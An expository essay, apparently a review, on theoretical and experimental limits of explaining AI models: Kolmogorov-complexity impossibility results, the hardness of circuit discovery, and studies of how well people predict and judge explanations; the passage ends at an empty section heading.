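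Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that four accounts of explanation familiar from the philosophy of science apply to neural networks just as they would to any scientific phenomenon, so a network is explainable however complex it is. On their view, a record that traces an output back through every weight explains that output, even if nobody could read it in a lifetime. Complexity does make an explanation harder to understand, and their remedy is interpretation, which turns one explanation into another that is easier to understand. An interpretation may cover all or part of the original explanation, and may preserve it exactly or only approximately. The open question is how much of a large model's explanation must be lost to make it readable.

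### The shortest program

To prove anything about that loss, we need a measure of length that doesn't depend on how someone happened to word the explanation. Kolmogorov complexity provides one. For a function *f*, it is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes *f*:

K(*f*) = the smallest |*p*| such that U(*p*, *x*) = *f*(*x*) for every input *x*

Here *p* is a program, |*p*| is its length, and U is a fixed general-purpose computer. Changing the computer or the programming language changes K by at most a constant, because a translator of fixed length can let a program in one language run in another. That constant is negligible for very complex functions but may matter for simple ones. K is also uncomputable. Writing a 500-bit program proves that K is at most 500, but no general method can rule out a shorter one.

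*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats both the model and its explanation as functions from inputs to outputs. It counts an explanation as interpretable if its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it, is below some threshold. The central result, the complexity gap theorem, is that if an explanation *g* has lower Kolmogorov complexity than the model *f*, then *g* and *f* give different outputs on at least one input.

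To prove this by contradiction, suppose that *g* and *f* agree on every input. Then the shortest program for *g* also computes *f*, so K(*f*) is at most K(*g*). This contradicts the assumption that K(*g*) is less than K(*f*).

Rao's version requires *g* to be shorter by some fixed margin, but the proof never uses the margin and relies on almost nothing except the definition of K. K depends only on a function's inputs and outputs, so two functions that always agree must have the same K. The theorem states the contrapositive, that two functions with different K must disagree on some input, which is true of functions in general and not just AI models.

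The theorem also doesn't show how large the disagreement is. Suppose a model reads ten-bit strings and copies the first bit to its output, except on one arbitrary string, where it outputs the opposite bit. Picking out one string among 1,024 takes 10 bits, so the explanation "it copies the first bit" saves about 10 bits by ignoring the exception. This explanation is right on 1,023 strings, but the theorem doesn't distinguish it from one that is wrong on half of them. Hendrycks and Hiscott could reply that the one exception may be the dangerous input, and the theorem doesn't show whether it is.

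Rao makes a stronger claim, that any explanation simpler than the model has an *expected error* above zero. Expected error is the average error, with each input weighted by how often it occurs. The claim can fail if some inputs never occur. Suppose a model copies the first bit when the string ends in 0, and looks up its answer in a table of 512 coin flips when the string ends in 1. If strings ending in 1 never occur, the explanation "it copies the first bit" has an expected error of zero, although it is about 500 bits shorter than a full description of the model.

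Rao tries to deal with this case by replacing the model with a simpler one that gives the same answers on the inputs that do occur. Rao argues that adding corrections for the remaining inputs would then describe the original model in fewer bits than its shortest program, which is impossible. But the corrections in this example are the 512 coin flips, so the description is no shorter than that program.

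The failure matters in practice because researchers test explanations on samples of data. An explanation can be far simpler than the model and match it on every input in the sample, yet be useless for predicting what the model does with unfamiliar inputs.

### Most functions have no short description

A counting argument gives a better idea of how bad a short explanation can be. There are 1,024 ten-bit strings, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to assign each of them an output of 0 or 1. The number of programs with at most *k* bits is

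1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^*k* = 2^(*k*+1) − 1

and each program computes at most one function. With *k* = 1,003, there are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁴ programs for 2¹⁰²⁴ functions, so they cover less than one function in a million (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). Nearly every function of ten bits therefore needs more than 1,003 bits. None needs much more than 1,024, because a program can always contain the whole table of answers along with a short instruction for looking them up.

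An approximate explanation of a random function can be somewhat shorter than an exact one. Rao states that for almost all functions of *n* bits, any explanation shorter than about 2^*n* − *n* bits is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This claim is too strong, because a program could store the right answers for 60% of the inputs and answer 0 to the rest. It would get about half of the rest right by chance, so it would be wrong on only about 20% of all inputs, using a little over 60% of the bits in the full table of outputs. Rao's calculation works for explanations up to about 18% of the length of the full table. For example, at most one in 1,024 ten-bit functions has an explanation of 173 bits or fewer that is right on three-quarters of the inputs.

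Trained networks, however, aren't drawn at random. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a network generalises to the extent that it picks up regularities in its training data, and regularities make a shorter description possible. A network trained on random labels can memorise them but has nothing to generalise from. So a network that does well on new inputs must compute one of the small minority of functions that are at least partly compressible, though the counting argument can't establish how compressible that function is.

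The same caution applies to Rao's proofs about smooth functions, whose output changes by only a limited amount when the input moves a short distance. One can approximate such a function by dividing the range of each input into equal intervals and storing one output value for each box in the resulting grid. With ten intervals per input, the grid has 100 boxes for two inputs and 10²⁰ for 20 inputs. Rao argues that this growth is why models with many inputs are hard to explain. But the grid shows only that this many values are enough. A function that always outputs 7 is smooth and can be described by one number, however many inputs it has. Rao also states a minimum error for explanations of a given length that is supposed to apply to every smooth function, but for the same reason it can hold only for the functions that are hardest to approximate.

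### Complex tasks and completely faithful explanations

Rao's gap theorem doesn't take into account how well the model performs, but a theorem by Suzuki and Wang (2026) in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* does. They prove that four conditions can't all hold at once: the task is complex, the AI system does it well, the explanation is interpretable, and the explanation is completely faithful. "Completely faithful" here means that a computer, using a fixed rule for reading explanations, could work out the system's output probabilities from the explanation to any desired precision.

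For an input *x*, an output *y* and a completely faithful explanation *e* of what the system does on *x*, their inequality in bits is

−log₂ Q(*y* | *x*) + *L*·|*e*| + 2 log₂(*L*·|*e*| + 1) ≥ C(*y* | *x*) + *c*

Q(*y* | *x*) is the probability the system gives to *y*, so the first term is small when the system predicts the output well. |*e*| is the length of the explanation in characters, and each character takes at most *L* bits. C(*y* | *x*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *y* given *x*. The constant *c* doesn't depend on the system, the input or the output. If *y* is the right output, the inequality connects the system's performance to the difficulty of the task. Suzuki and Wang also prove a version in which every term is an average over the inputs and outputs that occur.

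The inequality follows from a two-part code. Anyone who has the explanation can calculate the system's probabilities and use them to encode *y* in about −log₂ Q(*y* | *x*) bits, because likely outputs get short codes. The explanation and the code together are a program that produces *y* from *x*, so they can't be shorter than the shortest such program. The remaining term on the left accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends and the code begins.

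Suppose a language model has memorised a passage and recites it perfectly on request, and the shortest program that outputs the passage is 6,000 bits long. The first term is then close to zero, so the explanation has to supply nearly all 6,000 bits, which is about 850 characters at 7 bits per character if we ignore the constant. In effect, a completely faithful explanation of what the model does with this request has to contain the passage.

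The bound matters only for outputs that are hard to generate from a short program but that the system predicts well. If the right answer to a request were 6,000 fresh coin flips, no short program would produce it, but no model could predict it either. Even the best possible model would have a first term of 6,000 bits, so the inequality would allow the explanation to be almost empty.

The bound is also modest for any one reply. A program can always produce *y* by containing it, so C(*y* | *x*) is never much larger than *y*. The inequality therefore can't require the explanation of a single answer to be much longer than the answer, and 850 characters is a paragraph. A completely faithful explanation of the whole system has to work for every input, so it must be at least about as long as the largest minimum length the bound sets for any single input. That length depends on the task, and Suzuki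 and Wang acknowledge that their measure of a task's complexity is practically impossible to compute.

Suzuki and Wang treat shortness as necessary but not sufficient for interpretability. People can read and remember only so much text, so an explanation that is too long isn't interpretable. This is enough for an impossibility proof, because ruling out short explanations also rules out interpretable ones. They consider the objection that a long explanation may be easy to follow if it is repetitive, such as "01" written a million times. But a short program could print that text, and the program would itself be a short explanation. The proof gives no reason to think that short explanations are understandable.

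### Large networks with short programs

All of these theorems are about the complexity of a function, not the number of components in the network that computes it. Any neuron in a network can be replaced with a thousand copies, each with a thousandth of the original's effect on the next layer. This adds 999 neurons but changes neither the outputs nor the Kolmogorov complexity of the function. A model with a terabyte of weights might therefore compute a function that has a short program, a possibility that the comparison between terabytes and kilobytes leaves out. Suzuki and Wang say that their result extends to internal activity if it is treated as part of the output. That would be a step towards mechanistic faithfulness, but the result would still be a limit on program length.

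A short program can also be very hard to understand. For example, a standard random-number generator could produce a billion weights for an untrained network from a short seed. The generator, the seed and the network's layout would then make up a complete program of perhaps a few thousand bits. Anyone with a computer could run it and predict every output, but someone who only read it would learn almost nothing about what the network does with a given input. Rao's suggestion that Kolmogorov complexity corresponds to the least mental effort needed to understand a function is therefore hard to accept, since the computer that runs the shortest program may do all the work.

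In principle, the training code, data and random seed are enough to reproduce a trained network. But Stein and Raidl (2026) argue in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* that even researchers with full access to the training process may not understand how the network learned. Small differences in the starting weights can lead to very different results, and the learning process feeds back on itself and is sensitive to the training data. Their argument supports part of Hendrycks and Hiscott's comparison of AI to complex systems, but it concerns how the weights change during training, and a training process that is hard to follow could still produce a mechanism that is easy to describe.

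The theorems don't rule out incomplete explanations. An explanation can be local, covering only some inputs, partial, covering only one behaviour, or approximate, with a known rate of error. Rao argues that local explanations can be much simpler than global ones and still be accurate where they apply. Suzuki and Wang recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining the parts that matter for the application. Their theorem covers only perfect faithfulness, so they leave open how much faithfulness an explanation has to lose as it gets shorter. To find out for a real network, researchers have to simplify the network and measure the loss.

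### The difficulty of finding the smallest circuit

Even if a network has a small mechanism, it still has to be found. Méloux and colleagues checked every subset of neurons in their tiny XOR networks, but this is impossible for a network with 300 neurons, which has 2³⁰⁰ subsets, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, proved that finding the smallest sufficient circuit in a simple layered network is NP-hard. They defined a sufficient circuit as a set of neurons that gives the network's output when it runs alone. The result holds whether the circuit has to match the network on a single input or on all inputs. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large family of well-known puzzles for which nobody has found a fast general method, and most computer scientists believe that none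 exists.

One of their proofs turns a puzzle about graphs into a network. The puzzle gives a set of people and a list of who knows whom, and asks whether some group of *k* people all know each other. Adolfi and colleagues build a network with one neuron for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. They set the weights so that the network has a sufficient circuit of

*k*(*k* − 1)/2 + *k* + 2

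neurons exactly when such a group exists. For a group of four, the circuit has six neurons for the pairs, four for the people and the two extra ones, which makes 12. A fast method for finding the smallest circuit would therefore also solve the puzzle fast.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025), by the same researchers, extended the analysis to many other searches, including the search for neurons whose ablation changes the output. Most of these were also hard, and restricting them to shallow networks or small circuits didn't remove the difficulty. Assuming the standard conjectures, many of these problems have no fast method that guarantees a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest. Finding a circuit that matches the network on every input is probably harder than finding one that matches it on a single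 input, but researchers can translate the single-input problem into a type of logic puzzle that existing software often solves quickly.

A less ambitious search is easy. It starts with the whole network, removes neurons one at a time until the output on the chosen input changes, and then puts the last neuron back. The result, which Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, gives the right output and contains at least one neuron that it can't do without. It may also contain any number of neurons that do nothing useful. Automated methods for finding circuits in language models work similarly, removing a component if doing so makes little difference. Adolfi and colleagues think this explains why the resulting circuits are often larger than necessary and fail on inputs outside the test data.

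These are worst-case results, and trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues allow for this but think the experimental evidence so far is against it. The results also cover only the difficulty of finding a small circuit, which may exist and be easy to read once found. The smallest circuit isn't necessarily the easiest to understand, however.

### Using a simple model from the start

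Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks people who make high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain complex ones. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she criticizes explanations that rely on surrogates, simpler models that imitate a complex one. A surrogate that was completely faithful to what the original computes would equal the original, which nobody would then need. Any other surrogate is wrong about some inputs. If it agrees with the original on 90% of cases, it gives a false account of the other 10%, and a person affected by a decision may not know whether their case is one of them.

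The first half of the argument relies on the same fact as Rao's theorem, that two models which always give the same outputs compute the same function. Their mechanisms may still differ, as with the parity machines, but this doesn't matter for Rudin's purposes. Once people make the decisions with a short rule list instead of the original model, the list's rules are the mechanism, and the explanation is faithful because there is no other mechanism for it to describe. The argument has less force against a circuit analysis of one behaviour in a language model, because such an analysis isn't meant to replace the model.

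Rudin's alternative requires a simple model that is accurate enough. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts have used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. She reports that a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS does.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, explain why simple, accurate models might be common. They study the Rashomon set, which contains all the models of a given type that are almost as accurate as the best one. Suppose that every complex model of that type has a simple model close to it, meaning that the two make similar predictions. If the Rashomon set is large enough to include everything within that distance of some accurate model, it must include a simple model too. Measuring the set directly is often impractical,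 so they suggest trying several different learning methods on the same data. If all of them reach about the same accuracy, the set may be large and a simple model may be worth looking for, although similar accuracy can have other causes.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) connects the size of the set of about equally good models to randomness in the outcomes. Whether a defendant is rearrested or a borrower defaults depends partly on chance, and a complex model trained on such data tends to fit both the real pattern and the chance events. It then does worse on new cases, so analysts switch to simpler types of model, and a larger share of these are about equally good. This would explain why simple models often do as well as complex ones on tables of data from criminal justice, lending and health care.

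It gives much less reason to expect a simple model that can recognise pedestrians or write essays. In these tasks the inputs are pixels or words, which mean little one at a time, and the right answer often depends on many of them together. Suzuki and Wang consider whether a short program could generate text as well as a large language model does. If so, they say, their four conditions would no longer conflict, because the task would not be complex after all. They doubt that such a program exists, because text generation worked poorly before large language models, but they present this as a hypothesis that no calculation can confirm.

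## Experiments on how well people use explanations of different size

The theorems about short explanations assume that longer ones are harder to use. Researchers have tested this by giving people explanations of different sizes and measuring how quickly and accurately they use them. Longer explanations usually take more time, but the kind of material added matters more than the amount. People can also predict the output of some very complex models after seeing only examples of it.

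### Rules about aliens

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, asked people to apply rules that supposedly came from a machine-learning system. The system recommended meals to aliens in one version and medicines in the other. Participants couldn't already know what aliens like to eat, so they had to rely on the rules. Each question introduced a new alien, so nothing learned about one alien helped with the next.

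The rules formed a decision set, a list in which each line pairs some conditions with some outputs. For example, one line might recommend dairy or vegetables if it is raining and the alien is grumpy, or if the alien is calm. A dictionary beside the rules listed the foods in each category. Participants used the rules for three tasks:

- In simulation, they chose a recommendation that would satisfy the alien.
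- In verification, they checked whether a given recommendation fitted the rules.
- In the counterfactual task, one observation about the alien changed, and they decided whether this changed the alien's satisfaction with the recommendation.

The researchers made the rules more complex by varying the number of lines from 2 to 10 and the number of terms in each output from 2 to 5. They also added up to five new concepts, each of which stood for a combination of conditions. In some questions, each concept had a name and its own line, while in others the conditions appeared in full wherever the concept came up. Each participant in this experiment answered both kinds. In a separate experiment, the same conditions appeared in two to five lines. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online and analysed the results of the 367 who passed the practice questions and didn't take long breaks.

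*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier study by much the same team, used only the verification task and analysed data from 452 people. The table compares the two studies. Each range covers the recipe and medicine versions, and a higher rating means participants found the explanation harder to use.

| Change to the rules | Extra seconds (Narayanan and colleagues) | Extra seconds (Lage and colleagues) | Change in difficulty rating, out of 5 (Lage and colleagues) |
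|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.3 to 3.8 | 1.0 to 1.2 | 0.05 |
| One more term in each output | 1.3 to 1.7 | 1.6 to 2.4 | 0.12 |
| One more new concept | 4.6 to 8.4 | 5.9 to 6.0 | 0.18 to 0.25 |
| Naming the concepts instead of writing them out | 11.8 to 15.3 | 7.9 to 13.0 | 0.12 to 0.23 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 2.1 to 2.4 | 0.9 to 1.9 | 0.06 to 0.07 |

New concepts slowed people down in both studies and both versions. The other effects on time were less reliable. In the later study, extra lines and terms had a statistically significant effect in only one version, and repetition had none in either. The time added by each extra line also fell by about two thirds between the studies, so the ranking of the effects is more trustworthy than their sizes in seconds.

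By the later estimates, going from two lines to ten adds about 9 seconds, and going from one new concept to five adds about 24 seconds. The comparison isn't quite fair, because readers can skip a line that doesn't apply, but Lage and colleagues wrote the questions so that people needed every new concept to reach the answer. The extra time may therefore come more from the number of reasoning steps than from the concepts themselves.

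Both teams had expected names to help. If a long condition appears twice, defining it once and then using its name can shorten the text. But the reader then has to find the definition, work out whether it applies and go back to the rule. Lage and colleagues suggest that people were faster with the written-out version because they could find the answer in one long line instead of two. If so, an explanation with a smaller description length can take longer to use.

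None of these changes clearly affected accuracy in the later study. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so any added difficulty probably slowed their responses instead. In the earlier study's medicine version, accuracy fell slightly with more lines but rose with more new concepts, perhaps because the harder questions made people think more carefully.

The task affected accuracy more than the size of the rules did. Counterfactual questions took 9 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, and the odds of a correct answer were 31% to 82% lower. Someone who can easily work out a recommendation from a set of rules may still struggle to see what would change it.

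The researchers wrote all the rules by hand, with no model behind them, so the rules participants saw were the whole mechanism. This suggests that a mechanism with more parts takes longer to follow when people have to work through it themselves. The results don't show whether a short summary of a large mechanism would be easy to use.

### Predicting a model and noticing its mistakes

Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used models that estimate house prices. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) report in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* that participants could predict the output of a linear model with two inputs but not of one with eight. Lage and colleagues add that people predicted less accurately when they couldn't see how the model worked, even after many examples.

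A linear model multiplies each input, such as floor area or the number of bathrooms, by a weight, then adds the results to a constant. This takes four operations with two inputs (two multiplications and two additions) and 16 with eight. An operation count measures the work needed for one prediction, which may be small even when the model is large. A balanced decision tree with 1,024 possible endings contains 1,023 questions, but a reader answers only ten of them to reach an ending. Lipton drew this distinction between the size of a tree and the work of using it.

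Operation counts fit the result with the aliens, because looking up a named concept adds a step. But they are a crude measure of effort, since multiplying 1,482 by 3.7 and checking whether a house has a garage each count as one operation. They also exclude the effort of working out which operations to perform.

Arora and colleagues report that participants in the house-price study couldn't correct the model's mistakes, even when the model used only two inputs. A person can predict the model's estimate if they know the weights and the inputs, but to notice a mistake, they also need some idea of the right price. For example, if a model uses only floor area and the number of bathrooms, anyone who knows the weights can calculate its estimate for a house with no roof. The calculation won't show that the estimate is far too high, because it doesn't take the roof into account.

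Shorter explanations can also leave people with a worse idea of how a system behaves. In a small qualitative study, Todd Kulesza and colleagues (2013) varied the explanations that came with a recommendation system. Lage and colleagues describe some of these explanations as more sound, meaning they contained nothing but the truth, and some as more complete, meaning they contained more of the whole truth. Completeness was important for building an accurate mental model, or internal picture of how the system behaves.

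This is consistent with the results with the aliens, where every explanation was complete and the extra material only added reading. With a real system, a short explanation may be short because it leaves something out. Suppose a music service recommends songs by artists a listener already plays, as well as songs popular with similar listeners. An explanation that mentions only the artists is quicker to read, but people can't use it to predict the recommendations based on similar listeners.

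The best amount of detail in an explanation depends on what people want to do with it. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bank that uses AI to assess loans. A rejected applicant may only want the main reasons, while an employee checking for illegal discrimination needs to know about every factor, however small. The researchers used simulated users to predict which kinds of explanation would help with which tasks, then tested those predictions on people. Faithfulness mattered for predicting a model's output and for checking whether it had used a forbidden input. Robustness, which means that the explanation changes little when the input changes a little, mattered more for counterfactual questions. The value of a short explanation depended on how much mental effort a person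 could put in.

### A simple classifier that people couldn't predict

Linear models are often considered interpretable because their mechanism is easy to describe. Arora and colleagues tested whether people could predict the output of a linear model that sorts hotel reviews into genuine and fake. The model gives every word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review. They also tested BERT, an early language model from Google, on the same task. The linear model was right about 88% of the time and BERT about 90%, compared with roughly 60% for people, so participants couldn't predict the models' answers well just by judging the reviews themselves.

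Participants first guessed how the model had classified a review. In the training rounds, they then saw its answer, along with highlights on the words an explanation method had identified as important. They could edit the review and watch the model's confidence and the highlights change. In the test rounds, they could still edit the review but saw no highlights. Each person worked through 30 reviews in about 90 minutes and, counting the edited versions, saw the model's response to about 225 different texts.

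The highlights hardly helped people predict the linear model. People who saw its true word weights guessed correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for those who saw no explanation and 50% for random guessing. The estimated benefit was 2.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.1 to 6.7). With only about 25 people in each group, the study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. None of the explanations of BERT clearly improved predictions either. Arora and colleagues cite two earlier studies, one on text and one on questions about images, that also found no clear benefit.

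A linear text classifier has one weight for every word in its vocabulary, so its mechanism is simple in form but has many parts. Participants learned some of the weights from the highlights, but a prediction depends on the sum of the weights across the whole review. Eight inputs were already too many for people with the house-price model, and a hotel review usually has far more than eight words.

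Participants did better at changing the models' answers than at predicting them. The best explanation of BERT came from a surrogate, a linear model that the researchers trained to imitate BERT. They highlighted words according to the surrogate's weights and listed the 20 words it most strongly associated with each answer. In the test rounds, people who had seen this explanation lowered BERT's confidence by 23.6 points on average, compared with 9.2 for people with no explanation. They reversed its answer for 32% of reviews, compared with 12%. But they predicted its answers correctly only 55.7% of the time, slightly less often than people with no explanation.

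This makes sense if people had learned which words push BERT towards "fake" but couldn't tell what it would predict from all the words together. The result also shows that an explanation can be useful without describing the model's own mechanism. The surrogate adds up fixed word weights, while BERT's treatment of each word depends on the words around it. Arora and colleagues didn't test whether anything inside BERT corresponds to the surrogate's weights.

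### Twenty-five ways to rank a feed

In all these studies, the researchers showed people something about how a model or set of rules worked. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, instead tested what people could learn from a model's behaviour alone, and they compared very simple algorithms with very complex ones. They argue that people can predict an algorithm if and only if it meets three criteria:

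- It is *available* if the concept it uses comes easily to mind in the situation. People who look at a social media feed readily think of likes, but not of commas.
- It is *compact* if its behaviour fits a single concept. Several quantities can form one concept, as likes, views and reposts do when people think of them as "engagement".
- It is *aligned* if a person who applies the concept gets the same results as the algorithm. The term has nothing to do here with whether an AI system follows human values.

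The criteria come from a theory of how people form mental models. A person has to recognise what a system responds to, combine this into a usable idea, and apply the idea to new cases. All three criteria depend on the person as well as the algorithm. For example, the legal limits of hate speech might be a single concept for a constitutional lawyer but a confusing mixture for anyone else.

The researchers pre-registered the experiment, publishing their hypothesis and methods in advance. They recruited 1,250 people in the United States and assigned each to one of 25 algorithms for ranking political posts from Twitter/X. Without being told what the algorithm was, participants saw a feed that had at the top posts it ranked very high and at the bottom posts it ranked very low. For each of several pairs of new posts, they then chose the one they thought the algorithm would rank higher. They received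 feedback on ten practice pairs but not on the 30 test pairs.

Participants' predictions were 85% accurate on average for the five algorithms that met all three criteria and 54% accurate for the other 20. Guessing would give 50%. The lowest accuracy among the five was 79.6%, and the highest among the other 20 was 61.6%. The table shows the accuracy for each combination of criteria, calculated from the researchers' regression coefficients and ignoring a small difference between the two recruitment platforms.

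| Criteria met | Algorithms | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All three | Likes; newest first; severe toxicity; factual presentation; writing quality | 89% |
| Available and compact | Caring; achievement; likes with random errors; factual presentation with random errors | 58% |
| Compact and aligned | First-person pronouns; odd digits; commas; references to time | 58% |
| Available and aligned | Four complicated combinations of engagement, quality, toxicity and factual presentation | 53% |
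| Aligned only | Two combinations of grammatical features | 58% |
| Compact only | First-person pronouns with random errors; references to winter | 53% |
| Available only | A mixture of conservative values; an engagement formula with random errors | 49% |
| None | Grammatical features with random errors; caring combined with commas | 48% |

The first row's figure is higher than the 85% average because the regression describes a typical participant, while people who did unusually badly pull down the average. Meeting two criteria was little better than meeting one or none. Meeting all three rather than none multiplies the odds of a correct prediction by about 9, based on adding together the regression's coefficients. Popowski and colleagues report a factor of 6.2 for this comparison, but that is only the extra effect of the three-way combination.

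### Complex rankers that people predicted and simple ones they didn't

GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, scored each post for writing quality and for how factual it seemed. A separate neural network scored severe toxicity. Participants predicted the rankings from all three scores with at least 79.6% accuracy, even though nobody could follow the calculations. Their accuracy was no better than about 60% for an algorithm that only counted first-person pronouns. They also had trouble predicting rankings based on counts of commas and odd digits.

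Complexity alone therefore didn't determine whether people could predict an algorithm. Ranking by likes or by date is simple, and people predicted both well. Some of the rankers that people predicted badly were also neural networks, including the ones for caring and achievement. These used BERT-based models that often misjudged the posts, so even someone with the right concept would get many answers wrong.

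The language-model rankers show that a complex mechanism can behave predictably. The pronoun counter doesn't show that a simple mechanism can be hard to understand, because participants had to discover its rule from examples. If the researchers had told them that the algorithm ranked posts by the number of first-person pronouns, participants could have counted the pronouns and got nearly every pair right. Popowski and colleagues acknowledge that such a rule is easy to use once a person realises what it is. Participants whose description completely matched their algorithm averaged 97.5%.

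The main difficulty was finding the rule. Only 133 of the 1,250 participants described their algorithm well, and 125 of them had one of the five algorithms that met all the criteria. People tended to settle on familiar ideas. When engagement played no part in the ranking, 44% of participants thought it did. When practice questions contradicted a simple idea, some participants added more factors without working out how to combine them, so their theories were hard to disprove but not much use for prediction.

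An explanation would probably help less with some of the more complicated formulas. One ranked posts by likes minus 20 times reposts, all divided by views. A participant with a calculator could do the three operations for each post in a pair, but without a calculator, knowing the formula might not be enough. The experiment can't separate the difficulty of discovering a rule from the difficulty of using it, because nobody was told the rule.

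### Are the three criteria necessary and sufficient?

The claim that the criteria are sufficient is partly true by definition. A person will correctly predict an algorithm's answers if the right concept comes to mind, they can treat it as a single idea, and applying it gives those answers. Popowski and colleagues say this follows from how they constructed the criteria. They tested whether researchers can judge in advance which algorithms meet the criteria. The gap between 79.6% and 61.6% suggests that researchers can, at least in clear cases.

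But the researchers chose mostly clear cases and classified them by their own judgement, with a yes or no for each criterion. In an earlier version of the study, people also predicted a ranking by likes divided by views significantly better than chance, although the researchers had classified it as not compact. The researchers found that many participants had succeeded by using other rules that happened to give similar rankings. Accuracy fell in a follow-up experiment with posts for which those rules no longer worked. The researchers then dropped this ranking from the final study, partly because it was unclear whether a two-part formula counted as compact. Popowski and colleagues report this openly, but the final experiment provides less evidence about borderline algorithms as a result.

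Showing that availability is necessary is also difficult, because it can change easily. Telling someone about the pronoun rule would make it available, so their success afterwards wouldn't count against the theory. A few participants guessed the comma rule without help, but one could say the rule was available to them. The theory would be easier to disprove if researchers measured the criteria separately before asking for predictions. Popowski and colleagues suggest measuring availability by asking people to list the rules they think a feed might follow, and alignment by comparing an algorithm's scores with each person's own ratings. For compactness, they suggest minimum description length, applied to what the algorithm is meant to do rather than to the code or weights that do it.

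The criteria also don't account for all the differences in accuracy. Five algorithms met all three criteria, but results for likes differed significantly from those for each of the other four. Popowski and colleagues think this may be because likes are especially available, which would make availability a matter of degree. The evidence so far supports a narrower claim than "if and only if". People given a short time and no explanation could predict rankings of political posts when the algorithm closely followed one familiar idea, and they usually failed when it clearly didn't.

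### What a correct ranking shows

Someone who knew the answer to only 70% of the pairs of posts and guessed the rest would score about 85%. The pairs were easy, because one post always came from the top eighth of the ranking and the other from the bottom eighth. Only about one in 32 randomly chosen pairs would meet that condition. The experiment doesn't show whether people could predict how GPT-4o would rank two posts of similar quality.

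Participants could also score well with the wrong rule. One person was right 87% of the time by putting the shorter post first, although her algorithm used likes, reposts and views. Two people got nearly perfect scores on the algorithm that counted pronouns by ranking posts of a certain age lower. These rules matched the algorithms by coincidence in this set of posts, but some overlaps were more systematic. Ranking by low toxicity gave the same answer as ranking by writing quality on 85% of the pairs, so someone who thought the writing-quality algorithm penalised rude posts could have done about as well as the average participant in the five best conditions. Few people in the writing-quality condition described the rule exactly, so at least some of the algorithm's apparent predictability may have come from participants using other rules that gave similar answers.

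For the likes algorithm, Popowski and colleagues used pairs of posts that ranking by replies, reposts or views would order the same way as ranking by likes. So a participant could get a perfect score with any of these four algorithms in mind, even though they rank other posts differently. New pairs could distinguish them, for example by comparing a post with many likes and few replies to one with few likes and many replies. A well-chosen set of pairs can therefore provide good evidence that someone understands an algorithm's behaviour.

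No set of pairs can show that someone understands the mechanism, because different mechanisms can produce the same ranking, as the three parity machines gave the same answers. Popowski and colleagues aimed to measure only whether people can predict outputs from inputs. They note that this can be enough for someone browsing a feed for entertainment, but that spotting an algorithm's errors often requires knowing what happens inside it.

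## Experiments on which explanations people find convincing

People's ratings of an explanation mostly measure its plausibility, but they would still be useful if people tended to prefer faithful explanations. Psychologists have long studied what makes people like an explanation, mostly using everyday events and invented diseases rather than AI models. In some experiments, researchers know how probable each explanation is, so they can check whether people prefer the more probable one.

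### One disease or two

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to imagine they were doctors on an alien planet with a patient who had two symptoms. One disease always caused both symptoms, while two other diseases caused one each. The students chose the explanation they found most satisfying. When they knew nothing about how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease.

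This is a reasonable choice if all three diseases are equally rare. If each affects 50 of the planet's 750 aliens, independently of the others, then one alien in 15 has the first disease and only one in 225 has both of the other two. So Lombrozo ran a second experiment, in which 144 new participants learned how common each disease was, with numbers that varied from person to person. In the most extreme version, 50 aliens had the disease that causes both symptoms, while 610 and 620 had the other two. This made the two-disease diagnosis about ten times as probable, but 39% of participants still found the single disease more satisfying.

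Fewer participants chose the single disease as it became less probable. But as a group, participants chose as if they had initially thought it was about four times as likely as the two-disease diagnosis (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 6). Lombrozo's regression implies that the two-disease diagnosis had to be roughly four or five times as probable as the single disease before half of them would choose it. Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to be the reason, since most participants could solve a separate problem that required the same calculation, and solving it made little difference to their diagnosis.

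People chose the simpler explanation much less often when they were given the result of the calculation. In one version, the two-disease diagnosis was 1.5 times as probable as the single disease, and 61% of people who knew only how common each disease was chose the single disease. In a later experiment, Lombrozo also told participants that about 73 aliens had both of the other diseases and 50 had the single disease, and only 17% chose the single disease. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one had a smaller and not statistically significant effect.

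People will therefore give up a simple explanation when they see direct evidence against it. Someone comparing two accounts of a neural network without ablation results has no such evidence, so they may prefer the simpler account only because of what they expected beforehand.

### Causes left unexplained

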